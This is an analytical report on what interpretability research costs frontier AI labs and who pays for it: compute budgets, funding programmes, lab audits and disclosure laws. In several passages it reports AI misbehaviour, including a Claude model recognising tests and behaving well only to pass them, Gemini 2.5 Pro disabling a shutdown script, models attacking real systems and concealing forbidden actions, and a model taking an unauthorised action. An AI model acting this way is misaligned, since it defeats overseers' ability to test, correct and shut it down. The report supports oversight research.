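| 10% of effective compute | 17 days | 6 weeks |
| 16.8 million features at all 120 layers (45% on top) | 2 months | 5 months |
| ParityTransformer, at 8 times the compute | 11 months | 2.3 years |
| Tenfold loss | 1 year | 2.5 years |
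| Weight-sparse model, at 100 to 1,000 times the compute | 2 to 3 years | 5 to 7.5 years |

How much delay a lab can accept depends on how far behind its competitors are. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that in cybersecurity, the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. If effective compute grows tenfold a year (*g* = 10), a closed lab at the frontier could give up about 71% of its effective compute before falling that far back. At *g* = 2.5, it could give up 39%. The gap may differ in other fields. If it were three months, the shares would be 44% and 20%.

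The leading closed labs have less room for delay when competing with one another, because a lead may last only until the next release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report published on 1 September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports new records on several outside benchmarks. Anthropic published the card for the next version by early December. That interval of about three months is longer than a 17-day delay but shorter than a five-month one.

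The formula understates the delay if interpretability takes compute from the experiments that produce better algorithms, since *g* would then fall. A lab whose effective compute grew ninefold a year instead of tenfold would fall another 17 days behind every year.

A lab can also lose time by waiting for interpretability results before releasing a finished model. Dense training of the 16.8-million-feature dictionary takes over a week on 512 H100s, but would take about nine hours on 10,000 if the work split perfectly. A lab that wants a new dictionary before each release can keep the wait short only by using a large cluster when other teams probably want it too.

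### Which budget pays

Labs spend a small part of their research compute budgets on the training runs that produce released models. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that these runs took 9.6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Based on the spending that two Chinese companies disclosed when they went public in January 2026, final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Without its Hailuo video models, MiniMax's figure would be about 12%.

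All three estimates have wide error bars, and they measure shares of spending, not FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a big training run does, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher. But their estimated share of spending was well under a quarter at all three companies, which differ greatly in size.

If the final run takes about a tenth of R&D compute, an overhead equal to 10% of the run's compute is only 1% of the R&D total. Spreading that overhead across all R&D compute cuts the delay from 17 days to under two at *g* = 10, or from six weeks to four days at *g* = 2.5. Even the dictionaries for all 120 layers would take only about 4% of R&D compute and delay the lab by one to two and a half weeks.

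Even a small share of a research budget can be hard to get. An interpretability team competes for chips with other researchers, whose experiments may improve the next model within months. The team has to justify its share again at every budget meeting, and it usually can't promise a higher benchmark score in return.

The richest labs can afford the tools. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The $32 million set of dictionaries would take less than a thousandth of that, though the $28 billion billion-feature version for every layer would take more than half.

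Followers have much less to spend. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In the year that Denain and Wu studied, MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute and Z.ai spent $216 million. The $32 million set of dictionaries would take 23% and 15% of those budgets, though both companies' models are probably smaller than the reference model and would need cheaper dictionaries.

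Public accounts reveal little about how much is spent on interpretability now. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including a reported $4.1 billion for model training. It divides company spending into R&D compute, other compute, staff and everything else, but can't separate out staff costs for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Research* page lists interpretability as one of seven research teams, and the interpretability team accounts for 35 of the 232 posts credited to those teams, or 15%. That share is a poor guide to headcount and a worse one to compute, since a post about a probe counts the same as one about a dictionary with a trillion weights.

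### What a lab gets for its money

The best argument for paying is that interpretability can repair a safety test that has stopped working. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, a 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives an example from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that represented awareness of being tested and subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

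A lab deciding whether to release a model would want to know the difference between 0% and 8%. But researchers found it by steering, which needs only one direction and no dictionary. The DeepMind team notes that SAEs did not do better on this problem, despite the effort researchers had put into them.

Debugging could justify a dictionary on financial grounds alone. A 16.8-million-feature dictionary for one layer costs up to $330,000, so it would need only a 0.5% chance of saving a lab from repeating a $72 million training run to pay for itself. But it also has to outperform cheaper ways of finding the same fault, and the published audits mostly describe strange behaviour and give no estimate of money saved.

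Incidents also create demand for interpretability. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a post on the work of Anthropic's team, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Someone then has to work out why the model did it and explain this publicly. Lindsey argues that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time, which its written output may not reveal. A convincing explanation protects the reputation of the company that sells the model, and the benefit comes within weeks.

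The evidence that customers will pay for explanations is thinner. A bank that has to justify its decisions might prefer a model whose answers come with the real reasons behind them, but it might also settle for plausible written ones. Goodfire's detector for Rakuten is a real product, but it finds personal data and doesn't explain the model's answers. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Goodfire. So a large lab considered buying interpretability expertise, but the talks don't establish what it would pay or for which methods.

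### Who else benefits, and what else would do

Rivals can use much of what a lab pays to discover. Anthropic published the training code for its newest reading method, along with trained versions for popular open models, and Google DeepMind released both Gemma Scope suites publicly. Denain and Wu list several ways followers learn from frontier labs, including publications, rumours and knowing that something is possible. If a better dictionary design cost $50 million to develop, a competitor could probably copy it for far less.

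This argument applies to methods more than to audits. A dictionary trained on Claude describes Claude's activations, so it is of little use to a lab studying Gemini. A lab with purely commercial motives should therefore pay for audits of its own models but spend too little on inventing new methods. Yet labs have given away a good deal of expensive research. Publishing helps them hire researchers and look responsible, and many of the people involved care about the risks.

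Safety is also a shared benefit. If one lab prevents a disaster, everyone gains, but only that lab bears the delay. A lab that counts only its own losses will spend less on safety than society would want, even if its managers judge the danger correctly.

A cheaper method may be good enough, and this is probably a bigger obstacle to paying for interpretability than copying is. The DeepMind team gives an example with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was solving maths problems in a computer terminal. The model was told that it would shut down before finishing them all, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like a model trying to preserve itself. The researchers started with the simplest method, reading the model's written reasoning, and found that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied,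 so they didn't need to examine its activations.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a cheap method that examines a model's internals. It used the ordinary neurons of open-weight models, chosen by what activates them and what they add to the output, so there was no dictionary to train and no examples to label. The neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. If these results hold at frontier scale, a lab could get part of what a dictionary offers without paying to train one.

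Reading a model's reasoning is cheap only while the model writes it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As written reasoning becomes less useful for monitoring, labs have more reason to pay for tools that read activations. Those tools need not be dictionaries, since probes also read activations.

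### OpenAI's pledge

OpenAI has made the largest public promise of compute for this kind of work. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the effort 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by then, for use over four years. That compute was for the whole plan, and automated interpretability was only one part of it. The announcement also advertised jobs, and a large compute promise must have helped with recruiting.

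In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an article for Fortune, Kahn (2024) reported that the team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever had not received that share ten months after the promise. Half a dozen people familiar with the work said the team's total compute never came close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for extra GPUs in between, but managers routinely turned down this team's requests. Leike wrote on resigning that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members to other work. The company did not respond to Fortune's questions.

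Five of the sources said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then lost influence in the company. That would mean the team's compute depended on having a powerful sponsor. But another source said the team had trouble from the start, which would mean that even a powerful sponsor wasn't enough.

The pledge was also loosely worded. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. It covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, 20% of its 2023 compute is 1.3% of what it has three years later.

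OpenAI's failure to set aside the full 20% of effective compute looks more like ordinary competition between teams for scarce chips than a response to competition from other labs. The team didn't get close to 20%, and OpenAI refused its requests for much smaller amounts, which would have delayed the company by only days. By the delay formula, the full 20% would have delayed it by five weeks at *g* = 10 or three months at *g* = 2.5. Those delays are noticeable for a company in a race, so the failure also fits the view that this spending puts a lab at a competitive disadvantage.

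OpenAI kept paying for interpretability. It published the GPT-4 dictionary within weeks of the team's end and the weight-sparse models in 2025. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike by promising rigorous testing and close feedback from the models under development. Interpretability can contribute to both, but only if it produces results quickly.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

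Google DeepMind's team changed course for a different reason. According to *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), hoping they could put any activation into readable form, and judged progress by reconstruction error at a given sparsity. The team now considers this approach a tactical mistake, because it couldn't say what reducing the error without eliminating it was good for. It learned more from practical tasks, such as its tests on harmful prompts.

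Neel Nanda's team concluded that sparse autoencoders were useful for discovering unexpected things in a model, but not enough to justify what the field was investing in them. The team dropped the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. It now picks problems that matter for safety, tries the simplest methods first, and checks after about two weeks whether an approach shows promise. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that probes were "a really simple, really boring technique" that worked.

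Some outsiders objected to this, including a commenter on the post who argued that the most important scientific discoveries rarely start from a plan for how they will be useful, and that judging work by its near-term impact steers people away from them. The team concedes this might be true and thinks some researchers should keep doing curiosity-driven work, but it expects too many to choose that work anyway because they enjoy it.

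Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, after the change of direction, so the change was not simply a budget cut. The company was evidently willing to pay for a large dictionary project that outside researchers could use, even though its own team had moved most of its effort elsewhere. Meanwhile, its work on probes went into Gemini. Internally, the company favored cheap methods that protected a product, as we would expect if the case against paying for dictionaries is right.

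### Anthropic's audits

Anthropic has the longest public record of using interpretability before a release. After the Sonnet 4.5 audit in 2025, it used a more ambitious tool on Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, a pair of networks that both start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains them together to make the rebuilt activation as accurate as possible. Nothing in this training directly rewards true or readable descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as training went on. In the Opus 4.6 audit, they revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

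This tool costs far more to run than a dictionary. If the describing network is as large as the reference model and writes 100 tokens per activation, describing one activation takes as much compute as running the model on 100 tokens. At that rate, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript costs about $1.60, which is trivial for an audit. Doing the same for all customer traffic would multiply the cost of inference by about a hundred.

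Anthropic used interpretability selectively for Mythos 5.1. Its behavioural monitoring flagged worrying transcripts, and a Claude-based investigator then read the activations for signs that the model's internal state differed from what it had written. In some cases, the activations represented the model's output as made up. In others, they represented the environment as fake, which led the model to take an unauthorised action. People reviewed the results, and Anthropic judged that none indicated a significant misalignment concern.

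All the activations in that analysis came from an early snapshot of the model. Auditing a snapshot doesn't have to delay the release, but the model that customers get may differ from the one Anthropic examined.

Anthropic has also accepted a short delay. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company introduced a 24-hour window for alignment testing before its own staff could use the model in agentic tools, and interpretability researchers took part. By the delay formula, a one-day delay is equivalent to losing 0.3% to 0.6% of effective compute.

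These audits show that Anthropic pays for interpretability evidence when it prepares a release. They are weaker evidence that it would act on bad news, since it released both Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5.1. The company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low" around the time of Mythos 5.1, but attributed this to incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a change much like Google DeepMind's. Lindsey writes that its main goal used to be to understand fully how models work by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has turned to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, mainly watching for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic research. The two labs behind the largest series of published dictionaries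 have therefore moved away from trying to explain everything. They still employ interpretability teams, and Anthropic's may be more useful to the company than before, but neither lab is working towards a billion features at every layer.

### Paying for tools and accepting a weaker model

Everything in this record is a tool that a lab uses alongside its model. If the tool is useless, the lab loses some chip time and a few months of researchers' time, and customers never notice. An interpretable architecture is a much bigger commitment, because every customer gets the slower or less capable model for as long as the lab sells it.

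Labs sometimes accept a worse product for safety. Fable 5.1 comes with classifiers that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic admits that they also block some harmless ones. The company chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable there. When a classifier triggers, the system may hand the conversation to an older model.

But that sacrifice is narrow and easy to reverse. The classifiers affect only a few subjects, vetted customers can get access with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic has reduced false alarms since Fable 5. The classifiers also address a specific danger, that a more capable model could help someone attack a computer network. A weight-sparse model would be worse at every task, in return for a better understanding of risks that the lab may not be sure exist. A concept-based design like Steerling's would be much easier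 to accept because its penalty is small, although it explains only the last step of the computation.

On this evidence, competition doesn't stop a leading lab from spending up to a few percent of its research compute on tools, if they help with a release or an investigation soon. It very probably does rule out an eightfold loss, which would put a lab 11 months behind its rivals even at *g* = 10. If all the leading labs accepted that loss together, their order wouldn't change, but developers of open-weight models might overtake them. That would take longer if those developers mostly copy the frontier, because their progress would slow too.

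## Money from outside the frontier labs

A lab that counts only its own gains will turn down some interpretability work whose benefits to society would exceed its cost, because rivals can copy new methods and outsiders would bear most of the harm from a disaster.

Suppose an audit costs $32 million, as much as training dictionaries for every layer of the reference model, and lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. The audit reduces expected damage by $100 million. If the lab would bear only $2 billion of the damage, its share of that reduction is $20 million, so it would decline the audit. An outside payer could change that decision by contributing a little over $12 million. But the payer can't see the lab's estimates, so some of the money would pay for work the lab would have done anyway.

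In practice, most outside payers don't subsidise audits inside labs. They pay universities and small organisations to do research.

### US government programmes

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attack. Breaking Defense reported the plan's reasoning: engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan put the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in charge, together with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body for AI testing. The instruction is one sentence long and doesn't specify any funding.

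The resulting programme is AI Forge. DARPA's guide for universities, *AI Forge* (2026), argues that military uses raise problems with no immediate commercial payoff, so companies leave them "underfunded and under-explored". DARPA hopes that public research will show which approaches work and that frontier companies will then invest in them.

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information dated 1 June, described university projects lasting up to a year and costing $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several awards each year. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the website of the programme's research forum, gives a cap of $1.5 million per project for the first round. In August 2026, more than a year after the Action Plan, the site listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

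The cap covers salaries and overheads but not compute, which universities request separately. At the analyst rate of $150 an hour assumed earlier, $1.5 million buys 10,000 hours, or about 830 useful circuit traces. If a university could spend the money on chips instead, it could train five dictionaries of 16.8 million features each, with each dictionary covering one layer of the reference model.

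Only part of the programme's money will go to interpretability, which accounts for five of its 15 research challenges. Two of those five don't require looking inside a model. One is to trace failures in long interactions without access to internals, and the other is to evaluate AI systems that do science. If DARPA made ten awards a year at the cap and spread them evenly over the challenges, about $3 million a year would go to the other three interpretability challenges. A university can also submit only one proposal per round, so its interpretability researchers have to compete with their colleagues in security.

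AI Forge expects projects to release their results under permissive open-source licences. A public funder wants others to copy the work, whereas a company might see this as giving away its advantage.

*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a June 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, suggests other ways to pay but doesn't estimate their cost. The government could give tax credits to companies that do interpretability research or use interpretable systems. It could also make an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if someone builds it to an agreed standard.

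The standard is difficult to agree on because, according to the memo, ranking systems by interpretability is currently hard. A supplier might earn the payment with a poor product, like the partly random dictionaries that scored well in tests by Korznikov and colleagues. A tax credit avoids this problem because it rewards spending whatever the result, but it gives companies a reason to relabel other research as interpretability. Grants seem the better choice until there is a test that a weak dictionary would fail.

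According to IAPS's *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a second Federation memo proposed a research consortium of government and AI companies, with faster ways of awarding money. AI Forge's forum resembles that proposal.

### The UK's Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and the fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

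Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* converted the original £15 million to $20 million. At that rate, the enlarged fund is worth about $36 million and the average grant about $600,000. The whole fund could only just pay for the $32 million set of dictionaries. An average grant could pay for two single-layer dictionaries, with little left to pay people to study them.

Some of this outside money comes from the labs. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million (roughly $7.5 million), about a fifth of the total. OpenAI's contribution is about 0.015% of what it has committed to spend on compute in 2026. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services supplied compute, and DIGIT reported that the project offered up to £5 million in cloud credits.

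The fund covers all alignment research, meaning research on making AI systems act as people intend, so it spends at most £27 million on interpretability. The Alignment Project invited proposals for detecting lies from activations and for training sparse autoencoders "with a fraction of the cost or effort". But none of the three grants the institute chose to illustrate the range of its projects is mainly about reading a trained model's activations. The grants cover an AI system designed to reason more openly, the economics of rules for AI, and a more predictable training algorithm.

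Research on cheaper training looks like a good use of a small grant. A method that halved the cost of the $32 million set would save a lab $16 million the first time it trained one, 12 times the project's largest grant of £1 million. The saving would be smaller if the lab already used software that skips the zeros, and much smaller if it never planned to train the full set.

This funding is also irregular. In February 2026, the government and the UK AI Security Institute both promised a second round that summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A group that must retain engineers and store large volumes of activations can't easily plan around a single award.

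### Philanthropic grants

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, invited interpretability proposals until 26 May 2026. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project over one to three years, and applicants could request either funding for compute or access to Schmidt Sciences' own machines. It wants methods that detect deception by language models and steer them away from it. The methods have to outperform alternatives that don't use the model's weights. Work on better training objectives for sparse autoencoders is out of scope unless it also tests for improvements in monitoring or steering.

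These conditions fit the evidence that probes often match or outperform dictionaries at detection. Schmidt Sciences calls supervised probing the best current method for detecting deceptive behaviour. At $2,500 per probe, a $1 million grant would pay for 400 probes but only three large single-layer dictionaries.

Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a contest in which one set of teams tries to detect deceptive behaviour without knowing what the other set has prepared. This should be a harder test than most published benchmarks, because a team can't tune its detector to a known answer. Schmidt Sciences calls the programme a pilot and says good results may lead to a much larger investment. In a separate 2026 call on trustworthy AI, it offered up to $5 million per project.

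Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, runs the largest philanthropic programme in this area. According to Granted AI, a grants directory, it expects to spend roughly $40 million on technical AI safety research and could spend substantially more if it receives enough good applications. Interpretability falls mostly under "model transparency", one of the programme's five headings. An equal split would give that heading $8 million, a quarter of the cost of the full set of dictionaries. In an earlier round, Open Philanthropy spent $15.7 million on AI alignment research, including interpretability grants to researchers at Northeastern, Stanford, Princeton and other universities.

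Other safety funds may pay for little interpretability research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, which share more than $5 million awarded through calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors that check for scheming using an agent's visible behaviour rather than its activations.

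At the small end, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists a fund that makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. A $5,000 grant would cover training about 140 small dictionaries at $35 each, the cost in one benchmark study. A $200,000 grant would cover a 16.8-million-feature dictionary for one layer, but only if the software skipped most of the zeros in its calculations.

### Investors and customers

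Venture investors have put more into a single interpretability company, Goodfire, than any of these programmes plans to spend. Goodfire announced a $50 million round in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors, and a $150 million round in February 2026. Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B, has raised about $9 million.

Investors expect Goodfire to sell something, and its known customers have mostly bought help with a particular task. Rakuten uses Goodfire's detector to find personal data. *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, March 2025), a submission to the US government, reports that Goodfire has also worked with leading American biomedical organisations. It describes how researchers extracted tens of thousands of features from Evo 2, a model trained on genetic data, and are searching them for new findings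 in genomics. A drug company could profit from such a finding even if the features left much of the model unexplained.

This gives Goodfire little reason to build a complete dictionary of a frontier language model unless a lab pays for it. Investors, like labs, can't charge the public for preventing a disaster. But some of the work they fund is still useful for safety. For example, Goodfire's software for collecting activations from Kimi K2 would help anyone who wants to study a trillion-parameter model.

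Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, does some of its work under contracts with labs and governments to audit frontier systems. These contracts are closer to buying safety directly, although a lab that pays for an audit can choose what the auditor examines.

The table compares the main sums with the cost of chip time alone for three dictionary projects on the reference model. The two fund totals cover much more than interpretability, and Goodfire also has to pay staff and build products with its money.

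| Source of money | Amount | 16.8 million features, one layer ($270,000) | 16.8 million features, all layers ($32 million) | 1 billion features, one layer ($230 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Schmidt Sciences interpretability grant | $1 million | 3 dictionaries | 3% | 0.4% |
| Largest first-round AI Forge project | $1.5 million | 5 dictionaries | 5% | 0.7% |
| Alignment Project, all grants | about $36 million | about 130 dictionaries | 1.1 times | 16% |
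| Coefficient Giving, planned spending | about $40 million | about 150 dictionaries | 1.25 times | 17% |
| Goodfire, two funding rounds | $200 million | about 740 dictionaries | 6 times | 87% |

A typical outside project can therefore afford a large dictionary for a few layers at most. Covering every layer would take the entire budget of a national or philanthropic programme. Dictionaries with a billion features at every layer would cost $28 billion, far more than all of these programmes' budgets combined.

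### Dictionaries and credits from the labs

Labs also subsidise outside research by giving away finished tools. The two Gemma Scope suites are the clearest case, because most universities could not have produced them. At ordinary cloud prices, just storing the 110 petabytes of data behind Gemma Scope 2 would cost $2.2 million a month, more than the cap on a whole AI Forge project.

A free dictionary saves every later user the cost of training one, so this kind of gift helps many more researchers than a grant to one team. But it also influences what people study. Much of the published evidence on dictionaries comes from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, probably in part because good dictionaries for them were free, and those results may not hold for much larger models. Google also decides which models get the next suite.

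Compute credits leave researchers more choice, but what they can study depends on the type of credit. Cloud credits let a team run an open-weight model and record any of its internal activations. Credits for a company's API, the service through which outside programs use its models, normally buy only the model's outputs. They are useful for labelling features or testing a model's behaviour, but not for training a probe on a closed model. Schmidt Sciences and the Alignment Project offer both kinds.

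### Access to closed models

Even with $32 million, an outside team couldn't train dictionaries on a closed frontier model without the lab's permission, because it couldn't record the model's activations. AI Forge promises universities access to frontier-scale models, but there is no promise of weights or activations in DARPA's guide or the forum's answers to applicants.

Researchers outside the frontier labs study open-weight models. Bau and colleagues complained in 2025 that research on how reasoning models work had centred on China's DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI did not let outsiders examine the internals of its models, which Bau's group considered superior. Open models are good enough for developing many methods, but finding a hidden problem in Claude or GPT requires access to that model's activations.

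Bau and colleagues propose hosted access, based on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared research service that Bau directs. NSF supports NDIF with a grant of about $9 million. Researchers normally download a model to run experiments on it, but with NDIF they send their code to the computers that hold the model. The code can read or change activations while the model runs, and the researchers get the results back. The model's owner keeps the weights, monitors how researchers use the model and limits how much they can download.

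Hosting a copy would be cheap compared with the other costs. The reference model's weights take up about 780 gigabytes in 16-bit precision, so they need at least ten H100s, which cost about $260,000 a year to rent. A heavily used service would need more chips, plus engineers and security staff.

The download limit is a bigger constraint. To prevent theft, an owner might cap each user's total downloads well below the size of the weights. But the activations for the 40-billion-token training run are 1.3 petabytes, about 1,700 times the size of the weights. A 780-gigabyte allowance would cover only 24 million tokens at one layer. The finished dictionary would also be larger than the model, so a team would have to train it inside the service and leave it there, on chips provided by the owner or a public funder. The limit hardly affects probes, which are only about 32 kilobytes each. Hosted access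 could therefore open closed models to probing and steering fairly soon, but large dictionaries would need a much bigger commitment.

It is less clear that labs would agree. Bau and colleagues say the arrangement prevents copying, but detailed activations might still help a rival imitate a model or learn how the lab trained it. Experiments could also expose weaknesses that the lab would rather find first. Bau and colleagues have an interest in the proposal, since they include NDIF's director and the chief scientists of Goodfire and Transluce, all of which would benefit from more access. Bau and colleagues suggest a working group at the US standards institute to write common technical rules, and dedicated public computers for interpretability research.

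A lab gives up less when it grants access by contract, because it can choose the researchers and the questions they study. The Federation of American Scientists recommends agreements in which government agencies look for security weaknesses in a model and interpretability researchers then investigate the causes. Such an agreement could give a few trusted researchers the activations they need without opening the model to everyone. But the lab has to get something in return, such as the government's knowledge of security threats, and it can refuse terms it dislikes unless the law or a large customer requires access.

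## Rules and purchasing that could change the labs' choice

As of December 2026, the main US state laws on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice require labs to describe how they assess catastrophic risks. A lab could use interpretability evidence in that assessment, but none of these rules requires it to look inside its models.

### What the disclosure rules ask for

California's law came first. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and puts its main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to the signed text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

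None of these provisions mentions interpretability. Probes or circuit traces would fit best under the heading on models that circumvent oversight, but a lab could comply without ever recording a model's activations.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has nearly the same list of topics but requires labs to describe them "in detail". It also lets the state's financial regulator make rules, so the regulator might later ask for more specific evidence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same list and adds an audit. Its disclosure sections don't mention interpretability either.

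The EU comes closest to asking labs for interpretability. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists a lack of "appropriate model explainability or transparency" among the possible sources of systemic risk. Companies that sign the code promise both their own evaluation teams and outside evaluators adequate access to the model, including activations and gradients "as appropriate". Evaluators can therefore cite the code when they request activations, although the lab has a large say in what is appropriate.

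Another clause, which could matter more, requires signatories to use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. An evaluator could argue that these techniques now include steering, which Anthropic used to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. A lab could dispute that, because the code's examples are more conventional, such as fine-tuning and better prompts.

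In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that labs should publish how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which ones were behaving more responsibly. He thought it was too early to mandate the tests themselves because it wasn't clear what a law should require. The state laws adopted disclosure but didn't extend it to interpretability.

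Adding that question would cost a lab very little, since the lab would only have to describe work it had already done. A lab with nothing to report might build some probes to avoid looking careless, and a hundred of them cost about $250,000.

Labs can keep their promises vague. The state laws partly deal with this problem by making a lab follow its own framework and by banning materially misleading statements about it. If OpenAI had put its 20% compute pledge in such a framework, a regulator could have asked whether the company was keeping it. But a lab can change its framework as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days, and the fines are small compared with the $32 million a lab would save by promising dictionaries for every layer and not training them. BillTrack50 lists maximum fines of $1 million in California and, in New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million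 for later ones.

The compute threshold leaves a bigger gap. The reference model took 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so none of the three state laws would require a report on it. According to Kaplan's December post, the same should be true of most Claude models released in 2026. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would cover the reference model.

The state threshold could discourage interpretable designs. If an interpretable version of the reference model needed eight times the training compute, as the ParityTransformer might, it would use 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cross the threshold. The lab would then have to file reports that it could avoid by training an ordinary model of equal ability. Legislators could fix this if they defined frontier models by capability instead of compute, though capability is harder to measure.

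### Audits and conditions on release

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. New York considered a similar requirement but left it out of the final version of its law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

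In the Illinois audit, the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework section, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor doesn't certify that any model is safe. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the audit more broadly, as a move towards making companies show that their risk processes work as intended.

The lab's promises therefore largely determine what an auditor can ask for. Suppose a lab's framework commits it to checking the model's activations before each release for signs that the model recognises when it is being tested. The auditor could ask for the results, the error rate of the probes, and the name of whoever decided the results were acceptable. It could also ask which version of the model the lab checked. That question would have been useful for Claude Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic took the activations for its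 published analysis from an early snapshot.

The law gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work. An auditor who doubted a lab's claim might use this to request the model's activations, though the lab could answer that its written records were enough. Nobody will know what the phrase covers until the first audits. If the framework never mentions interpretability, the auditor has little basis for demanding it.

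The law lets labs require auditors to review material on the lab's premises and take no copies, which reduces the risk of theft. It also bars an auditor if either company has a financial interest in the other. That would probably stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic, which invested in it in 2025, unless Anthropic has sold its stake. Few other organisations have the skills, so conflicts of interest could make it hard to find an eligible auditor.

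Even a demanding interpretability audit would be cheap, at under $900,000. A thousand hours of an analyst's time, enough for about 80 useful circuit traces, would cost $150,000 at $150 an hour. Training a new 16.8-million-feature dictionary for one layer would cost up to $330,000, and labelling it up to $394,000. Because the audit is annual and isn't tied to a release, it shouldn't delay one, but a lab that releases a model every three months could release four between audits.

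DLA Piper (2026) reports that a Republican and a Democrat in Congress have published a draft "Great American AI Act", under which the government would license private organisations to audit large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme. Illinois would accept federal rules in place of its own only if the federal audits were at least as strict.

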